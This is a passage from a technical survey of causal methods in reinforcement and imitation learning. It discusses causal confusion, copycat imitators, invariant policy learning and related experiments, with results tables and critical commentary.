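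The graph may also be wrong. Huang and colleagues prove that, in linear tasks with normally distributed noise, the data determine the hidden variables only up to a rotation. A rotation can mix two variables, such as the lamp and the blind in the earlier example, and so add or remove arrows. The penalty favours graphs with few arrows but does not guarantee the right one. Huang and colleagues leave the general nonlinear case, which includes learning from images, to future work.

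The main experiment used CarRacing, in which a single image shows where the car is but not how fast it is moving. The encoder was trained on 10,000 episodes of random driving. The method selected 21 of the encoder's 32 variables, and a separate algorithm then learned to drive using those 21. The table shows the rewards after 2,000 training episodes with unrelated videos in the background. Dreamer learns by simulating future outcomes, and DBC learns a representation based on bisimulation.

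| Method | Reward ± standard error |
|---|---|
| Dreamer | 621 ± 124.5 |
| DBC | 803 ± 112.5 |
| Action-sufficient, learning from real driving | 938 ± 87.2 |
| Action-sufficient, also learning from imagined driving | 954 ± 98.6 |

The advantage over Dreamer is fairly clear, but the advantage over DBC is only about one standard error of the difference. The researchers also limited the other methods to 21 variables, a number taken from their own method that may not have suited the others. In a comparison without background videos, the same system did much worse without the selection step, which is better evidence for that step. In a ViZDoom game where the agent has to stay alive, a DQN using the selected variables survived about 400 steps longer on average than a recurrent DQN.

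Huang and colleagues write that their model of the task is fixed, whatever policy collected the data. This is true of the real mechanisms but not necessarily of a model estimated from limited data. In CarRacing, the encoder learned from random driving and was then used by a policy that did not drive at random. This is easier than the reverse, because random actions break many of the correlations that a settled policy creates. A harder test would be to train the encoder on a skilled driver's data and then force the car off its usual line.

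### Deleting past observations to see what matters

One can also start with the full history and remove whatever makes no difference. Gao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Fast Counterfactual Inference for History-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), illustrate the idea with an agent that starts half of its episodes with a key and the other half with a ball. Only the key opens the door. The agent happens to pass a television in 80 per cent of the episodes with the key and 10 per cent of those with the ball. After it has passed the television, the door therefore opens with probability

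0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) ≈ 0.89.

If somebody made the agent pass the television in every episode, the probability would be 0.5. The link between the television and the door comes from the agent's own route, so this is policy confounding.

To find out which observations matter, the method replaces some of them with zeros throughout the history and trains a network to predict what happens next from the rest. The network can give the door only a 50 per cent chance of opening without the key and the ball, but it predicts just as well without the television, so the agent can drop the television from its history. An ordinary recurrent network then processes the shortened history, and the policy acts on its output.

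With T time steps and |O| possible observations, testing every observation at every step takes about T × |O| tests. Gao and colleagues assume that when an observation occurs does not matter, which reduces the number to |O|. They also assume that only a few observations matter, so they can test large groups at once, discard the groups that make no difference and split up the rest.

Suppose there are 1,024 possible observations and only two matter. The method divides them into four groups of 256. At least two groups contain neither of the observations that matter, so four tests, one per group, let it discard at least half of the observations. Nine rounds leave the two that matter after at most 36 tests, instead of 1,024. The number of tests grows only logarithmically with |O|, the number of possible observations.

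Gao and colleagues compared the tree search with four kinds of memory network on mazes with signposts, on BabyAI (small grid worlds with keys, doors and boxes) and on a jigsaw puzzle for a simulated robot. The tree search needed the fewest samples in every maze and BabyAI task, and the two most advanced alternatives needed almost five times as many on the harder levels. On the jigsaw puzzle, only the tree search and an agent with complete observations succeeded. The table shows the training time in seconds for some of the methods. An LSTM is a standard recurrent network, and Working Memory Graph is a network that uses attention to retrieve stored information.

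| Method | Maze, level 1 | Maze, level 4 | BabyAI, level 1 | BabyAI, level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 277 | 13,950 | 1,560 | 22,506 |
| Working Memory Graph | 363 | 5,152 | 1,723 | 10,155 |
| Deletion without the tree | 23,146 | over 70,000 | 36,775 | over 70,000 |
| Tree search | 4,627 | 12,570 | 7,166 | 19,804 |

The deletion method is practical with the tree, but it still took about twice as long as Working Memory Graph on the hardest levels. Its need for fewer samples therefore helps most where data are hard to collect, as with a physical robot. In one maze and one BabyAI task, the method also picked out exactly the observations people had labelled as relevant, which attention networks failed to do.

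However, deleting an observation from a record tests only whether the remaining history predicts equally well, not what would follow if events had been different. If the data came only from the settled T-Maze policy, the method would therefore discard the signal, although early exploration data should prevent this while they remain in the replay buffer. Gao and colleagues measured how quickly agents learned and how much computing time they needed, but did not move a trained agent off its usual route.

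### Choosing actions that reveal hidden factors

The methods so far use whatever histories they are given. In *Causal Curiosity*, Sontakke, Mehrjou and colleagues (2020) instead train an agent to produce informative ones. They consider hidden factors that stay constant within an environment, such as the mass of a block. How far a block slides when pushed depends on its mass, its shape and the friction, so one push reveals little about any of them. Trying to lift the block reveals more about its mass, because success depends mainly on mass.

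The agent looks for such experiments as follows:

1. Try the same sequence of actions in all the training environments.
2. Sort the results into two clusters and score the sequence by how well the clusters describe the results.
3. Search for the sequence with the highest score, then label each environment by its cluster, for example "heavy" or "light".
4. Repeat the search separately within each cluster to find the next factor.

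Three factors take up to 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 experiments. In the fourth step, the agent acts like a scientist who studies the effect of size by comparing blocks of equal mass, except that it can only estimate which blocks have equal mass.

A high score means that the results fall neatly into two clusters, but more than one factor may have caused them. If every heavy block in training were also large, lifting would separate the blocks by both mass and size. Sontakke and colleagues justify the score by arguing that results with fewer causes should be simpler to describe, but this argument assumes that the causes act independently. The labels are also crude because they reduce a continuous quantity to two values.

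In simulations with a three-fingered robot, the agent learned to lift blocks to compare their masses and to push objects to tell spheres from cubes, without being rewarded for lifting or pushing. A standard planner needed about 2.5 times as much data to learn similar behaviours from a reward designed for them. Among simulated walking robots with different body masses, Half-Cheetah learned to do a front flip and Hopper learned to hop.

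The researchers then trained a PPO agent to move a block to a given place and orientation, with the labels from the experiments as extra inputs. Averaged over 10 seeds, it did much better on blocks with new masses and sizes than an agent trained on the same training blocks without the labels. The advantage was larger when both mass and size varied than when only mass did.

This tests new dynamics, which most of the other history encoders were not tested on. But the agent without labels also had no information from the experiments, so the result doesn't show that causal labels work better than, say, a recurrent network that reads the raw results. The comparison also doesn't test changed behaviour within one task. Causal curiosity could still help with policy confounding, because it gives an agent a reason to try actions it doesn't usually take.

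### More recent encoders

*Learning Causal States Under Partial Observability and Perturbation* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2025) addresses observations that are both incomplete and noisy. Its method, CaDiff, uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to reverse a gradual process of adding noise. CaDiff treats each observation as if it had already been through a few steps of this process, so it removes more noise than it adds during training. A second objective, based on bisimulation, trains a recurrent network to produce states that predict rewards and later states.

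"Causal" again refers to prediction. Li and colleagues define a causal state as one that gives the same probabilities as the current observation for the reward and the next state, whatever action follows. This definition is too weak for a partially observed task. If a robot's sensors show positions but not velocities, the latest observation alone meets the definition, although the robot needs the velocities to balance. The recurrent network may learn to keep the missing information, but the definition does not require it.

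The tests used three simulated robots, each with either the positions or the velocities missing, and added random noise to observations and rewards. Across the six tasks, CaDiff's return was at least 14.18 per cent higher than that of SAC, 29.42 per cent higher than that of DMBP (which only removes noise) and 136.63 per cent higher than that of DBC. The baselines did not include a version of SAC with a memory, so part of CaDiff's advantage over SAC may come simply from having a memory. Each update took CaDiff about 210 to 220 milliseconds, compared with 25 for SAC.

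Li and colleagues conclude that CaDiff remains stable under strong noise, but their results depend on the robot. The table shows the best return at each noise level among the settings they tried.

| Task | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.5 | Noise 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, positions only | 790.8 | 789.3 | 648.3 |
| Ant, velocities only | 573.8 | 615.4 | 538.2 |
| Hopper, positions only | 214 | 24.18 | 26.2 |
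| Hopper, velocities only | 183 | 50.17 | 48.96 |
| Walker, positions only | 285.1 | 34.01 | 35.8 |
| Walker, velocities only | 65.44 | 65.24 | 62.26 |

In three of the six tasks, the return fell by 73 to 89 per cent when the noise rose from 0.1 to 0.5. It stayed about the same when the noise rose to 1, but it was already too low to fall much further. Random sensor noise is also unrelated to the agent's route, so these tests don't show how CaDiff would handle correlations that come from its own policy.

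*The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) applies similar ideas to agents that store memories as separate entries and retrieve those that resemble the current situation. It treats each entry's vector as the sum of a causal part from the entry's content, a context part from the step at which the agent wrote it, and noise. Without a correction, the agent may retrieve an entry because its context matches, even if its content is irrelevant.

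All the entries from one step share the same context, so the method can average them to estimate the context part and subtract that estimate from each vector. The estimate improves with more entries, provided that their contents differ. If they all concern the same locked door, the average also contains information about the door, and subtracting it would remove information the agent needs. The word "causal" has yet another meaning here, since it describes where the vector came from and not whether the remembered event affects the reward.

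## Imitation learning from recorded demonstrations

An imitation learner learns from recordings of an expert, such as a human driver, usually without rewards. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains a network to predict the expert's action from what the expert observed. A single camera frame doesn't show the speed of the car in front, but a history of frames can. Yet networks that receive the history sometimes drive worse than networks that receive only the latest frame, even though they predict the expert's actions better.

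### Why more information can do harm

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, explain the problem with a camera that shows both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Braking lasts for many frames, so the light predicts the driver's next action very well, and a cloned policy may learn to brake only when the light is on. Once this policy controls the car, the light stays off and the car doesn't stop for pedestrians. If someone covers the dashboard, the network has to learn to look at the road.

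This is causal confusion, in which a policy treats an effect of the expert's actions as their cause. The light and the next action are correlated because earlier states and actions influence both. As in policy confounding, the correlation depends on who is acting, but here the expert creates it, and it no longer holds when the imitator takes over.

De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* as evidence from a realistic setting. A network that received the car's past positions had a lower perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on held-out recordings than one that did not (0.834 versus 0.989). But when driving, it averaged more collisions (6.49 versus 3.38) and needed more interventions (2.94 versus 1.30). Collision counts varied widely, with standard deviations of 5.72 for the network that received past positions and 2.55 for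 the one that did not.

For a more controlled test, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the observations in five tasks: MountainCar, in which a car must rock its way up a hill, the hopping robot Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the Atari games, the previous action appeared as a number in the corner of the screen. Policies that saw the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to match policies that did not see it, or never matched them. In Pong, adding the number improved the policy's predictions on held-out recordings but lowered its score in the game.

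### Testing which inputs are causes

Their remedy is to work out which inputs the expert really responds to. With n input variables, there are 2ⁿ possible causal graphs, since each variable either is or is not a cause of the expert's action. They write a graph as a list G of ones and zeros and train a single network for all the graphs:

π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G).

Here X ⊙ G means the inputs with every variable marked 0 in G blanked out. The network also receives G, which shows which variables are missing. Training uses a new random graph each time, so the network learns to imitate the expert as well as it can from any subset of the inputs.

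The second stage chooses a graph in one of two ways:

- In the trial version, the agent picks a graph, follows π_G for an episode and records the total reward.
- In the query version, the agent collects situations in which the policies for different graphs disagree most. It asks the expert what to do in them and scores each graph by how well its policy matches the answers.

A linear regression then estimates how much each variable adds to the score. This makes the search manageable, since Hopper's 14 variables give 16,384 possible graphs. The regression assumes that a variable adds the same amount whichever other variables the policy uses.

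The recordings alone were not enough to identify the causes. A standard statistical test checks whether a variable adds information about the expert's action beyond what the previous state and action provide. In MountainCar, the previous state and action determine the current state, so no variable adds much. The two real causes added 0.013 and 0.019 bits, while the misleading variable added 0.027 bits.

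In MountainCar and Hopper, the trial version needed only tens of episodes to find the correct variables and nearly match policies that had never seen the previous action. It also improved performance in all three Atari games, and in Pong and UpNDown it matched policies trained without the extra number on the same kind of compressed image. The query version did better than DAgger, a standard method in which the imitator acts and the expert labels the situations it gets into. DAgger needed hundreds of labels to reach similar rewards in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper. But expert queries did not work in the Atari games.

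The method needs inputs that separate causes from other variables. When the researchers rotated MountainCar's three inputs so that each became a mixture of the originals, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with trials and from −140 to −165 with queries. For the games, they relied on an encoder trained to reconstruct images, which isn't guaranteed to find the right variables. The version that uses trials also needs rewards, which most imitators don't have.

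A later method needs neither rewards nor expert queries. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) decide which variables to hide from the imitator by choosing the state in which an episode starts. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the method never hides a variable that influences the expert. The method still requires separated variables, and they tested it only on CartPole and Reacher, a simulated robot arm.

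### Imitators that repeat the previous action

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) studies the most common form of causal confusion. Suppose a driver waits at a red light for 50 frames and then drives for 50. A policy that always repeats the driver's previous action is right 98 times out of 99, and wrong only when the light changes. When this policy controls the car, the car never starts moving. An imitator can learn this policy whenever the expert's actions change slowly and the observation history reveals the previous action.

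In one study, researchers cloned experts on six simulated robots, giving the imitators two successive observations of the joint positions but no velocities. To detect whether the imitators were copying previous actions, they trained a separate network to predict each action from the previous nine. The network's error was lower for the imitators than for the experts on every robot, including Hopper, where it was 0.00107 for the imitator and 0.0086 for the expert. Some Half-Cheetah imitators never moved from their resting position.

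The remedy trains an encoder, whose output is e, against an adversary D that tries to recover the previous action. The encoder and the policy F minimise

L(F(e), aₜ) + λK − αL(D(e, aₜ), aₜ₋₁),

where L is prediction error, K is a penalty on how much information passes through e, and λ and α are weights. The last term rewards the encoder when the adversary fails.

The adversary also receives the current action aₜ, so information that aₜ shares with the previous action does not help it, and the encoder has to remove only what is specific to the previous action. This matters when, for example, the expert brakes twice in a row, because hiding everything about the earlier braking would also hide what the policy needs in order to brake now.

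The table shows average rewards over five training runs. DAgger made 1,000 expert queries on every robot except the humanoid, where it made 500,000.

| Robot | One observation | Two observations | Two, with the remedy | DAgger | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,240 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,120 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 812 | 4,963 |
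| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −15 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,170 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,270 | 1,336 |

The second observation helped on five of the six robots, but ordinary cloning wasted much of the value of this history. On Hopper, a version with only the adversary had about ten times the prediction error of ordinary cloning on held-out recordings, but earned more than twice the reward (683 compared with 293). Choosing between the two by prediction error would therefore have selected the worse policy.

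Part of the gain comes from the information penalty, which alone raised the reward to 2,030 on Ant and 1,260 on HalfCheetah. The adversary, which targets the previous action, mattered more on Hopper, where the penalty alone reached only 473. Wen and colleagues also had to know in advance that the previous action was the problem, and they report no significant improvement with images.

### Invariant Causal Imitation Learning

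If nobody knows which feature is misleading, recordings from several environments may reveal it. Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021), in *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, apply this idea to imitators that learn only from recordings, without rewards, a simulator or an expert to ask. Their method, ICIL, is similar to MISA, except that MISA learns from rewards.

The method assumes that every observation in environment e combines a state s with noise ηᵉ, x = q(s, ηᵉ), where q loses no information. The state contains everything the expert responds to, and its distribution and dynamics are the same in all environments. The noise contains everything else, such as scenery or irrelevant medical conditions, and can change differently in each environment. Environments must differ only through interventions on the noise, and no hidden variable may influence the expert's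 actions.

One encoder, φ, estimates s in all environments, and a separate encoder for each environment estimates ηᵉ. Training combines five loss terms:

- The invariance term is −H(C(φ(x))), the same penalty as in MISA. It trains φ to confuse a classifier C that tries to identify the environment.
- The dynamics term is the squared error in predicting the next observation, with separate models for s and ηᵉ, as in MISA. This keeps φ from becoming invariant by discarding everything.
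- The independence term is the mutual information between the estimates of s and ηᵉ, as measured by another network. It discourages the encoders from storing the same information twice.
- The imitation term is −log π(a | φ(x)), the ordinary cloning loss, but with φ(x) as the policy's only input.
- The energy term discourages the policy from straying into situations the expert never encountered.

The energy term uses a network E that is first trained so that exp(−E(x)) is proportional to how common an observation x is in the recordings. Training lowers the energy of the expert's observations and raises that of artificial ones. Given a recorded observation, the policy then chooses an action, and the dynamics models predict what the imitator would see next. The policy's loss includes the energy of this prediction, so the loss is higher when an action leads to an unfamiliar observation.

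This only partly replaces practice. Each calculation starts from an observation the expert made and looks one step ahead, so it can discourage a first mistake but doesn't teach the policy how to recover from a long series of them.

In a new environment, the imitator needs only φ and the policy, so it doesn't have to learn a new noise encoder.

### How ICIL compares with IRM

Bica and colleagues tested ICIL on CartPole, Acrobot (a two-link pendulum) and LunarLander (a spacecraft-landing game). They added copies of three state variables, multiplied by 1 in one training environment, by 2 in the other, and by random numbers between −1 and 1 in the test. In the Atari game BeamRider, they tilted the training images 10 degrees to the left or right and kept the test images upright. With 1 to 20 demonstrations from each training environment, ICIL consistently did better than the other methods in the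 test, over 10 runs. In CartPole, removing the invariance term hurt performance most.

They also added the IRMv1 penalty to four existing imitation methods, using each method's imitation loss as the risk. In the control tasks, this generally didn't improve the results and made training less stable.

The second experiment used intensive care records from the MIMIC-III database. The imitator had to predict whether doctors would put a patient on a ventilator. The researchers divided 6,000 patients equally among two training environments and one test environment, and added 20 artificial variables. These matched the doctors' decisions 10 per cent of the time in one training environment, 20 per cent in the other and 80 per cent in the test environment. The table shows how often each method agreed with the doctors in the test. RCAL, ValueDICE and EDM are other methods that learn only from recordings.

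| Method | Without IRM | With IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 78.3% | 79.1% |
| RCAL | 79.0% | 78.9% |
| ValueDICE | 79.4% | 76.6% |
| EDM | 78.6% | 78.1% |
| ICIL | 85.5% | – |

ICIL clearly outperformed the baselines, but they did not fail in the way expected from the experiment's design. A policy that relied on one of the artificial variables, predicting the opposite of its value, would be right about 85 per cent of the time in training and 20 per cent in the test. Ordinary cloning was right 78 per cent of the time, so it must have relied mainly on the real medical measurements. ICIL's advantage may therefore come partly from something other than ignoring the artificial variables, such as its additional training on predicting the next observation.

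Bica and colleagues argue that IRM suits imitation poorly because it ignores how actions affect later states. This could explain the control results, but the ventilator test scored each decision separately and no policy treated a patient. Tuning is another possible explanation, because the researchers kept each method's settings when they added the IRM penalty, and IRM was very sensitive to its settings in earlier experiments.

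All three groups of patients also came from one database. If one hospital had sicker patients than another, the invariance term would push φ to discard information about how ill a patient is, just as MISA's penalty can remove information about how dirty the plates are.

ICIL also has no obvious way to detect a policy that copies the previous action. If the same expert drives in both training environments, the link between successive actions is the same in each, so the classifier cannot detect it, just as MISA's would fail to detect the T-Maze habit. The energy term may not help either, because a car that remains stopped at a traffic light looks much like many of the recordings.

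### The argument that the fault is feedback

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that copying is not a causal problem. A confounder in the strict sense is a hidden common cause, but the imitator in the experiments of de Haan and colleagues could see every relevant variable. With unlimited recordings covering every combination of inputs, cloning would find the right policy. They attribute the failure to limited data or an unsuitable network, and say that feedback then makes small errors worse. For example, an imitator that brakes by mistake sees that it has just braked, which makes it brake again.

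They are right about the definition. But a network trained on limited recordings could still rely on either the brake light or the pedestrian, and finding the causes is one way to decide which it should use. The more practical question is what an imitator needs besides recordings, and Spencer and colleagues distinguish three cases. In these, T is the number of steps, ε is the imitator's error rate on the recordings, and C is the limit on how much more often the imitator visits any state than the expert does.

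| Situation | Worst-case extra mistakes from cloning | What is enough |
|---|---|---|
| The network can represent the expert's policy | None, with enough data | More recordings |
| It cannot, but the expert sometimes visits every state the imitator reaches | About CTε | Recordings and a simulator |
| It cannot, and the imitator reaches states the expert never visits | About T²ε | An expert who answers new queries |

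With 100 steps, an error rate of 0.1 per cent and C = 5, the two bounds are 0.5 and 10 mistakes. In the middle case, the imitator can run its policy in the simulator, find which recorded states it visits more often than the expert did, and give those recordings more weight in training. Spencer and colleagues prove that, if the weights are accurate, this reduces the bound to about Tε, or 0.1 mistakes in the example.

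They could not demonstrate the benefit on standard benchmarks because cloning already worked too well. With 25 demonstrations, cloning scored 500 on CartPole, the same as the expert, and 3,258 on Hopper, where the expert scored 3,554. They also report "reasonable results" on de Haan and colleagues' tasks with better optimisation and different networks. This weakens the evidence that those failures required a causal remedy. It is less relevant to the robots of Wen and colleagues, whose imitators lacked information that the experts had.

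de Haan and colleagues' own results partly support the feedback view. They tried generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which practises in the task until its trajectories resemble the expert's. On Hopper, adding the previous action made no significant difference to GAIL. However, GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes, compared with tens for the causal search, and it did no better than chance on the Atari games. The causal search was faster partly because it used rewards.

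### When the expert knows more than the imitator

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, consider a real hidden variable, a context c that stays fixed during an episode and that only the expert can see. They show that an imitator trained only on recordings can misread its own history. Suppose it infers the context from its past states and actions by Bayes' rule, as if the expert had produced them:

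p(c | h) ∝ p(c) Πᵢ πᴱ(aᵢ | c, sᵢ) P(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, c).

The factor πᴱ is the probability that the expert would have chosen the action. This is correct for the expert's recordings, because the expert's choices reveal what the expert knows. But the imitator's own actions reveal nothing new about the context, so the factor should be left out:

p(c | h) ∝ p(c) Πᵢ P(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, c).

In causal terms, the imitator should treat its own past actions as interventions, do(a).

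In one example, one of five levers is correct throughout an episode. The expert knows which one, while the imitator only gets unreliable feedback after each pull. Suppose the expert chooses correctly 90 per cent of the time and the feedback is wrong 20 per cent of the time. The imitator pulls lever 1 at random and gets negative feedback. The probability that lever 1 is correct should fall from 20 to 6 per cent. If the imitator treats its own pull as if the expert had made it, the probability instead rises to 69 per cent, because an expert would rarely pull lever 1 unless it was correct. Each further pull of lever 1 with negative feedback multiplies its odds against any other lever by 9, so the imitator keeps pulling it.

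If the feedback is wrong only 1 per cent of the time, each negative result multiplies those odds by 0.36 instead, and the imitator tries another action. This explains why Swamy and colleagues found that slight changes in the two error rates could abruptly switch the imitator between success and failure. When it failed, the imitator was still right only one time in five after 2,000 steps. An imitator trained through interaction matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information. Recordings of a less reliable expert were also more useful, much as random actions helped in the Frozen T-Maze.

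They prove that interaction, through either practice in the task or queries to the expert, lets an imitator match the expert's average performance in the long run if the context can eventually be inferred from the history and early mistakes can be undone. They also argue that interaction is necessary to prevent errors from compounding, so methods that use only recordings lack a strong guarantee. Wen and colleagues' method can still help in practice, but DAgger with 1,000 queries did much better than it on Reacher and Walker2d.

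### Where interaction is not enough

Some hidden information never reaches the imitator. *Causal confounds in sequential decision making* (Swamy, 2022) gives the example of a car whose sensors miss a stop sign. If other cars slow down, the imitator can infer that it should stop too. On an empty road, it can't, however much it has practised. Even if the imitator detects its mistake, it may be too late to recover, for example if the car has already driven off a cliff.

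Noise in the demonstrations can also mislead cloning. If persistent wind pushes a drone off course while the pilot tries to fly straight, it affects both the drone's position and its next recorded movement, so cloning learns to swerve. Swamy describes a remedy using instrumental variables, a method from causal inference. It predicts the current state and action from the previous state, then learns the relation between the two predictions. The previous state influences the current one but came before the disturbance, so the predictions leave the disturbance out. This works only if the wind is too brief to have affected the previous state as well. In simulated control tasks, the method matched the expert where ordinary cloning struggled.

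Interaction also exposes only the correlations that fail to hold in the environment where the imitator practises. Practice in a driving simulator will reveal that repeating the last action leaves the imitator stuck at traffic lights. But if the simulator always shows the same scenery, practice won't reveal that the policy depends on it. ICIL addresses this second problem and can also learn from hospital records when experimenting on patients would be unacceptable.

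## Policies learned from logged decisions with hidden variables

An imitator that learns from hospital records is trained to copy the doctors' decisions. If the records also show how each patient fared, a learner can look for a policy that does better than the doctors. However, it can't try that policy out, and the records often lack some of the information that determined the outcomes.

Information missing from the records can make a learned policy less reliable even if the doctors never used it, because its relation to the recorded measurements may differ between hospitals. If the doctors did use it, the records are also misleading about each treatment's effect, as in the clinic where the analyst could not see the patients' ages.

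### One decision per case

*Invariant Policy Learning* (Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues, 2021) studies decisions in which the person choosing the action used only recorded information. Its setting is the contextual bandit, in which each case involves one decision and the action has no consequences after the reward. The agent sees covariates X, such as a patient's age and weight, chooses an action A and receives a reward R, which may also depend on hidden variables U.

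In a multi-environment contextual bandit, the cases come from several environments, such as hospitals. The distribution of the observed variables X and hidden variables U can differ between environments, but the reward for an action A is generated by the same mechanism, R = f(X, U, A, noise), in all of them. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected reward in its worst environment, counting environments that are not in the training data.

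A simplified version of their example shows the difficulty. Suppose U is an unrecorded genetic factor, X₁ is a laboratory reading that the gene affects, and X₂ is the severity of the symptoms:

- X₁ = γU + noise;
- R = X₂ + U for action 0, and R = −(X₂ + U) for action 1.

U, X₂ and the noise in X₁ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The number γ depends on the laboratory's equipment, so it differs between hospitals. In a hospital where γ = 1, a high reading suggests a high U, and the best policy chooses action 0 when X₂ + 0.5X₁ is positive. A more cautious policy uses only X₂ and chooses action 0 when it is positive. The table shows the expected rewards of both policies.

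| Hospital | Policy using X₂ only | Policy using X₁ and X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 (training) | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Same readings, but unrelated to the gene | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| γ = −1 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| γ = −3 | 0.80 | −0.21 |

In the last hospital, the policy that uses the reading does worse than always choosing the same action, which earns 0 on average.

### Why invariance matters only when something is hidden

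In the regression example that motivated IRM, the unreliable variable was an effect of the target. This can't happen in a contextual bandit, because the covariates come before the action and the reward. If X contains everything that influences the reward, the expected reward for a given x and action is the same in every environment, and so is the best action for that x. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that the learner can then pool all the data, use every covariate and ignore the environments. In the example, an agent that could see U would not need the laboratory reading.

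Even with hidden variables, pooling data across environments remains optimal as long as the recorded covariates account for all of the environment's influence on the reward. This result assumes unlimited data. With a small data set, a policy can still learn a chance correlation with an irrelevant variable, as the ordinary linear model did in the test of MISA.

### The worst-case guarantee

A set of covariates is invariant if, under a policy that uses only that set, the reward has the same distribution given those covariates in every environment. An invariant policy uses only the covariates in such a set. In the example, the set containing only X₂ is invariant, but no set that includes X₁ is.

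Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that the invariant policy with the highest reward in the training environments does at least as well in every environment as always taking the same action. Under further assumptions, they prove that no other policy has a higher expected reward in its own worst environment.

Both results require that an invariant set exists and that the learner can identify it. In practice, this means that any set that is invariant in the training environments must stay invariant elsewhere. The second result also requires that:

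- every hidden variable directly affects the reward;
- for every environment, there is another possible one with the same distribution of covariates in which the unstable covariates carry no information about the hidden variables.

The second row of the table is an environment of this kind. If no such environment could occur, ignoring X₁ might be a mistake. For example, if γ were always close to 1, the cautious policy would lose about 0.18 of reward in every hospital.

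### Testing invariance on another policy's data

The logged data come from an earlier policy π₀. If π₀ used the unstable covariates, an invariant set can look unstable. Suppose the doctors in the example chose action 0 for 90 per cent of patients with a positive reading and action 1 for 90 per cent of the others. Among patients with X₂ = 0, the average reward is then 0.45 in a hospital where γ = 1 and −0.45 in one where γ = −1. The difference comes from the doctors' use of X₁, so an ordinary test would reject X₂.

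The remedy is to resample the records so that they look like the work of a test policy π that uses only the covariates in question. The chance of selecting a record depends on the ratio

π(a | x) / π₀(a | x).

If the test policy chooses between the two actions with equal probability, this ratio is 0.56 when the doctor took the usual action and 5 when the doctor took the unusual one. After resampling, the average reward at X₂ = 0 is zero in both hospitals, which is the correct value.

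However, choosing actions by coin flip can hide real differences. In this example, the rewards of the two actions cancel, so the average reward is also zero at every value of X₁. The theory assumes that such exact cancellations don't occur. Saengkyongam and colleagues also offer a safer version that tests each action separately. At X₁ = 1, action 0 earns 0.5 on average in the first hospital and −0.5 in the second, which shows that the reading is unstable.

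The full method tests every subset of the covariates, finds the best policy for each accepted subset and keeps the policy with the highest estimated reward. ICP would keep only the variables that all the accepted subsets share. The method requires a known or estimated π₀, which must give every action a positive probability. The guarantee for the test also requires the resample to grow more slowly than the square root of the number of records, so the test leaves out most of the records in a large data set.

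### Simulations and warfarin doses

Saengkyongam and colleagues first simulated a problem like the example, with three actions. They trained policies on 10,000 records from two or six environments and tested them in many new ones. The worst losses of the policy that used both covariates grew as the new environments differed more from the training environments, while the invariant policy's losses stayed within a limit.

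A second simulation repeated the invariance test 500 times at each of five sample sizes, from 1,000 to 81,000 records. The test usually accepted the invariant set, and it accepted the other sets less often as the data grew. For the same total number of records, it detected unstable sets better when the records came from more environments.

They then used real data on warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose varies widely between patients. The data set covers 5,700 patients from 21 research groups on four continents and includes each patient's optimal dose. The researchers sorted the groups into four clusters by the racial composition of their patients, as a stand-in for continents, and used each cluster once as the test environment. The policy used 10 features to choose a low, medium or high dose. The reward was evidently meant to be minus the distance from the optimal dose, although the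 printed formula omits the minus sign.

On the original data, the invariant method did about as well as two methods that ignored the environments. The clusters may not have differed enough for invariance to help, or the recorded features may already have captured what mattered. A search for causes of the reward, using the same intersection rule as ICP, identified none at the 5 per cent level. A further analysis suggested that race, a gene called VKORC1, or both were causes.

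To create a case where invariance should matter, the researchers hid the two genetic features and added an artificial one that depended on them differently in each cluster. The invariant method now got a higher reward than the other two in most test clusters, and nearly as high a reward as a version set up in advance to avoid the artificial feature. In one cluster it failed to discard that feature, possibly because the three training clusters were too similar for its test to detect the instability.

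### When only the effect of the action is invariant

Full invariance is a demanding condition. If patients at one hospital recover faster whatever treatment they receive, the distribution of outcomes differs between hospitals, but this is no reason to treat the patients differently. Saengkyongam, Pfister and colleagues (2023), in *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, therefore require only that the effect of the treatment be the same. For covariates x, treatment t and environment e, the expected outcome must have the form

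E[Y | x, do(t)] = ψ(x, t) + ν(x, e).

The second term can change between environments but doesn't depend on the treatment, so it doesn't affect which treatment is best. In one of the paper's examples, an untreated patient with x = 0 has an expected outcome of 2 in one environment and −2 in the other. Treatment raises these to 3 and −1, an effect of 1 in both. In general the effect is 1 + x, so the right policy is to treat everyone with x above −1. On a sample from this example, a test of full invariance rejected x with a p-value of 0.01, while a test of effect invariance accepted it with a p-value of 0.64.

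The earlier guarantees still hold, with small changes. The best policy based on an effect-invariant set does at least as well in a new environment as giving everyone the same treatment. Under a condition similar to the earlier one about uninformative covariates, it also has the largest worst-case improvement over a baseline treatment. Sonar and colleagues' IPO relies on a still weaker condition, that the best action is the same in every environment, which is not enough to guarantee either result.

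The researchers applied the idea to HeartSteps, a 42-day trial of a mobile app that encouraged 37 adults to walk more. Up to five times a day, the app decided at random whether to send a suggestion. The outcome was the logarithm of the number of steps in the next 30 minutes. The researchers treated each of the 27 people who had used the app as an environment, with an average of about 160 decisions per person.

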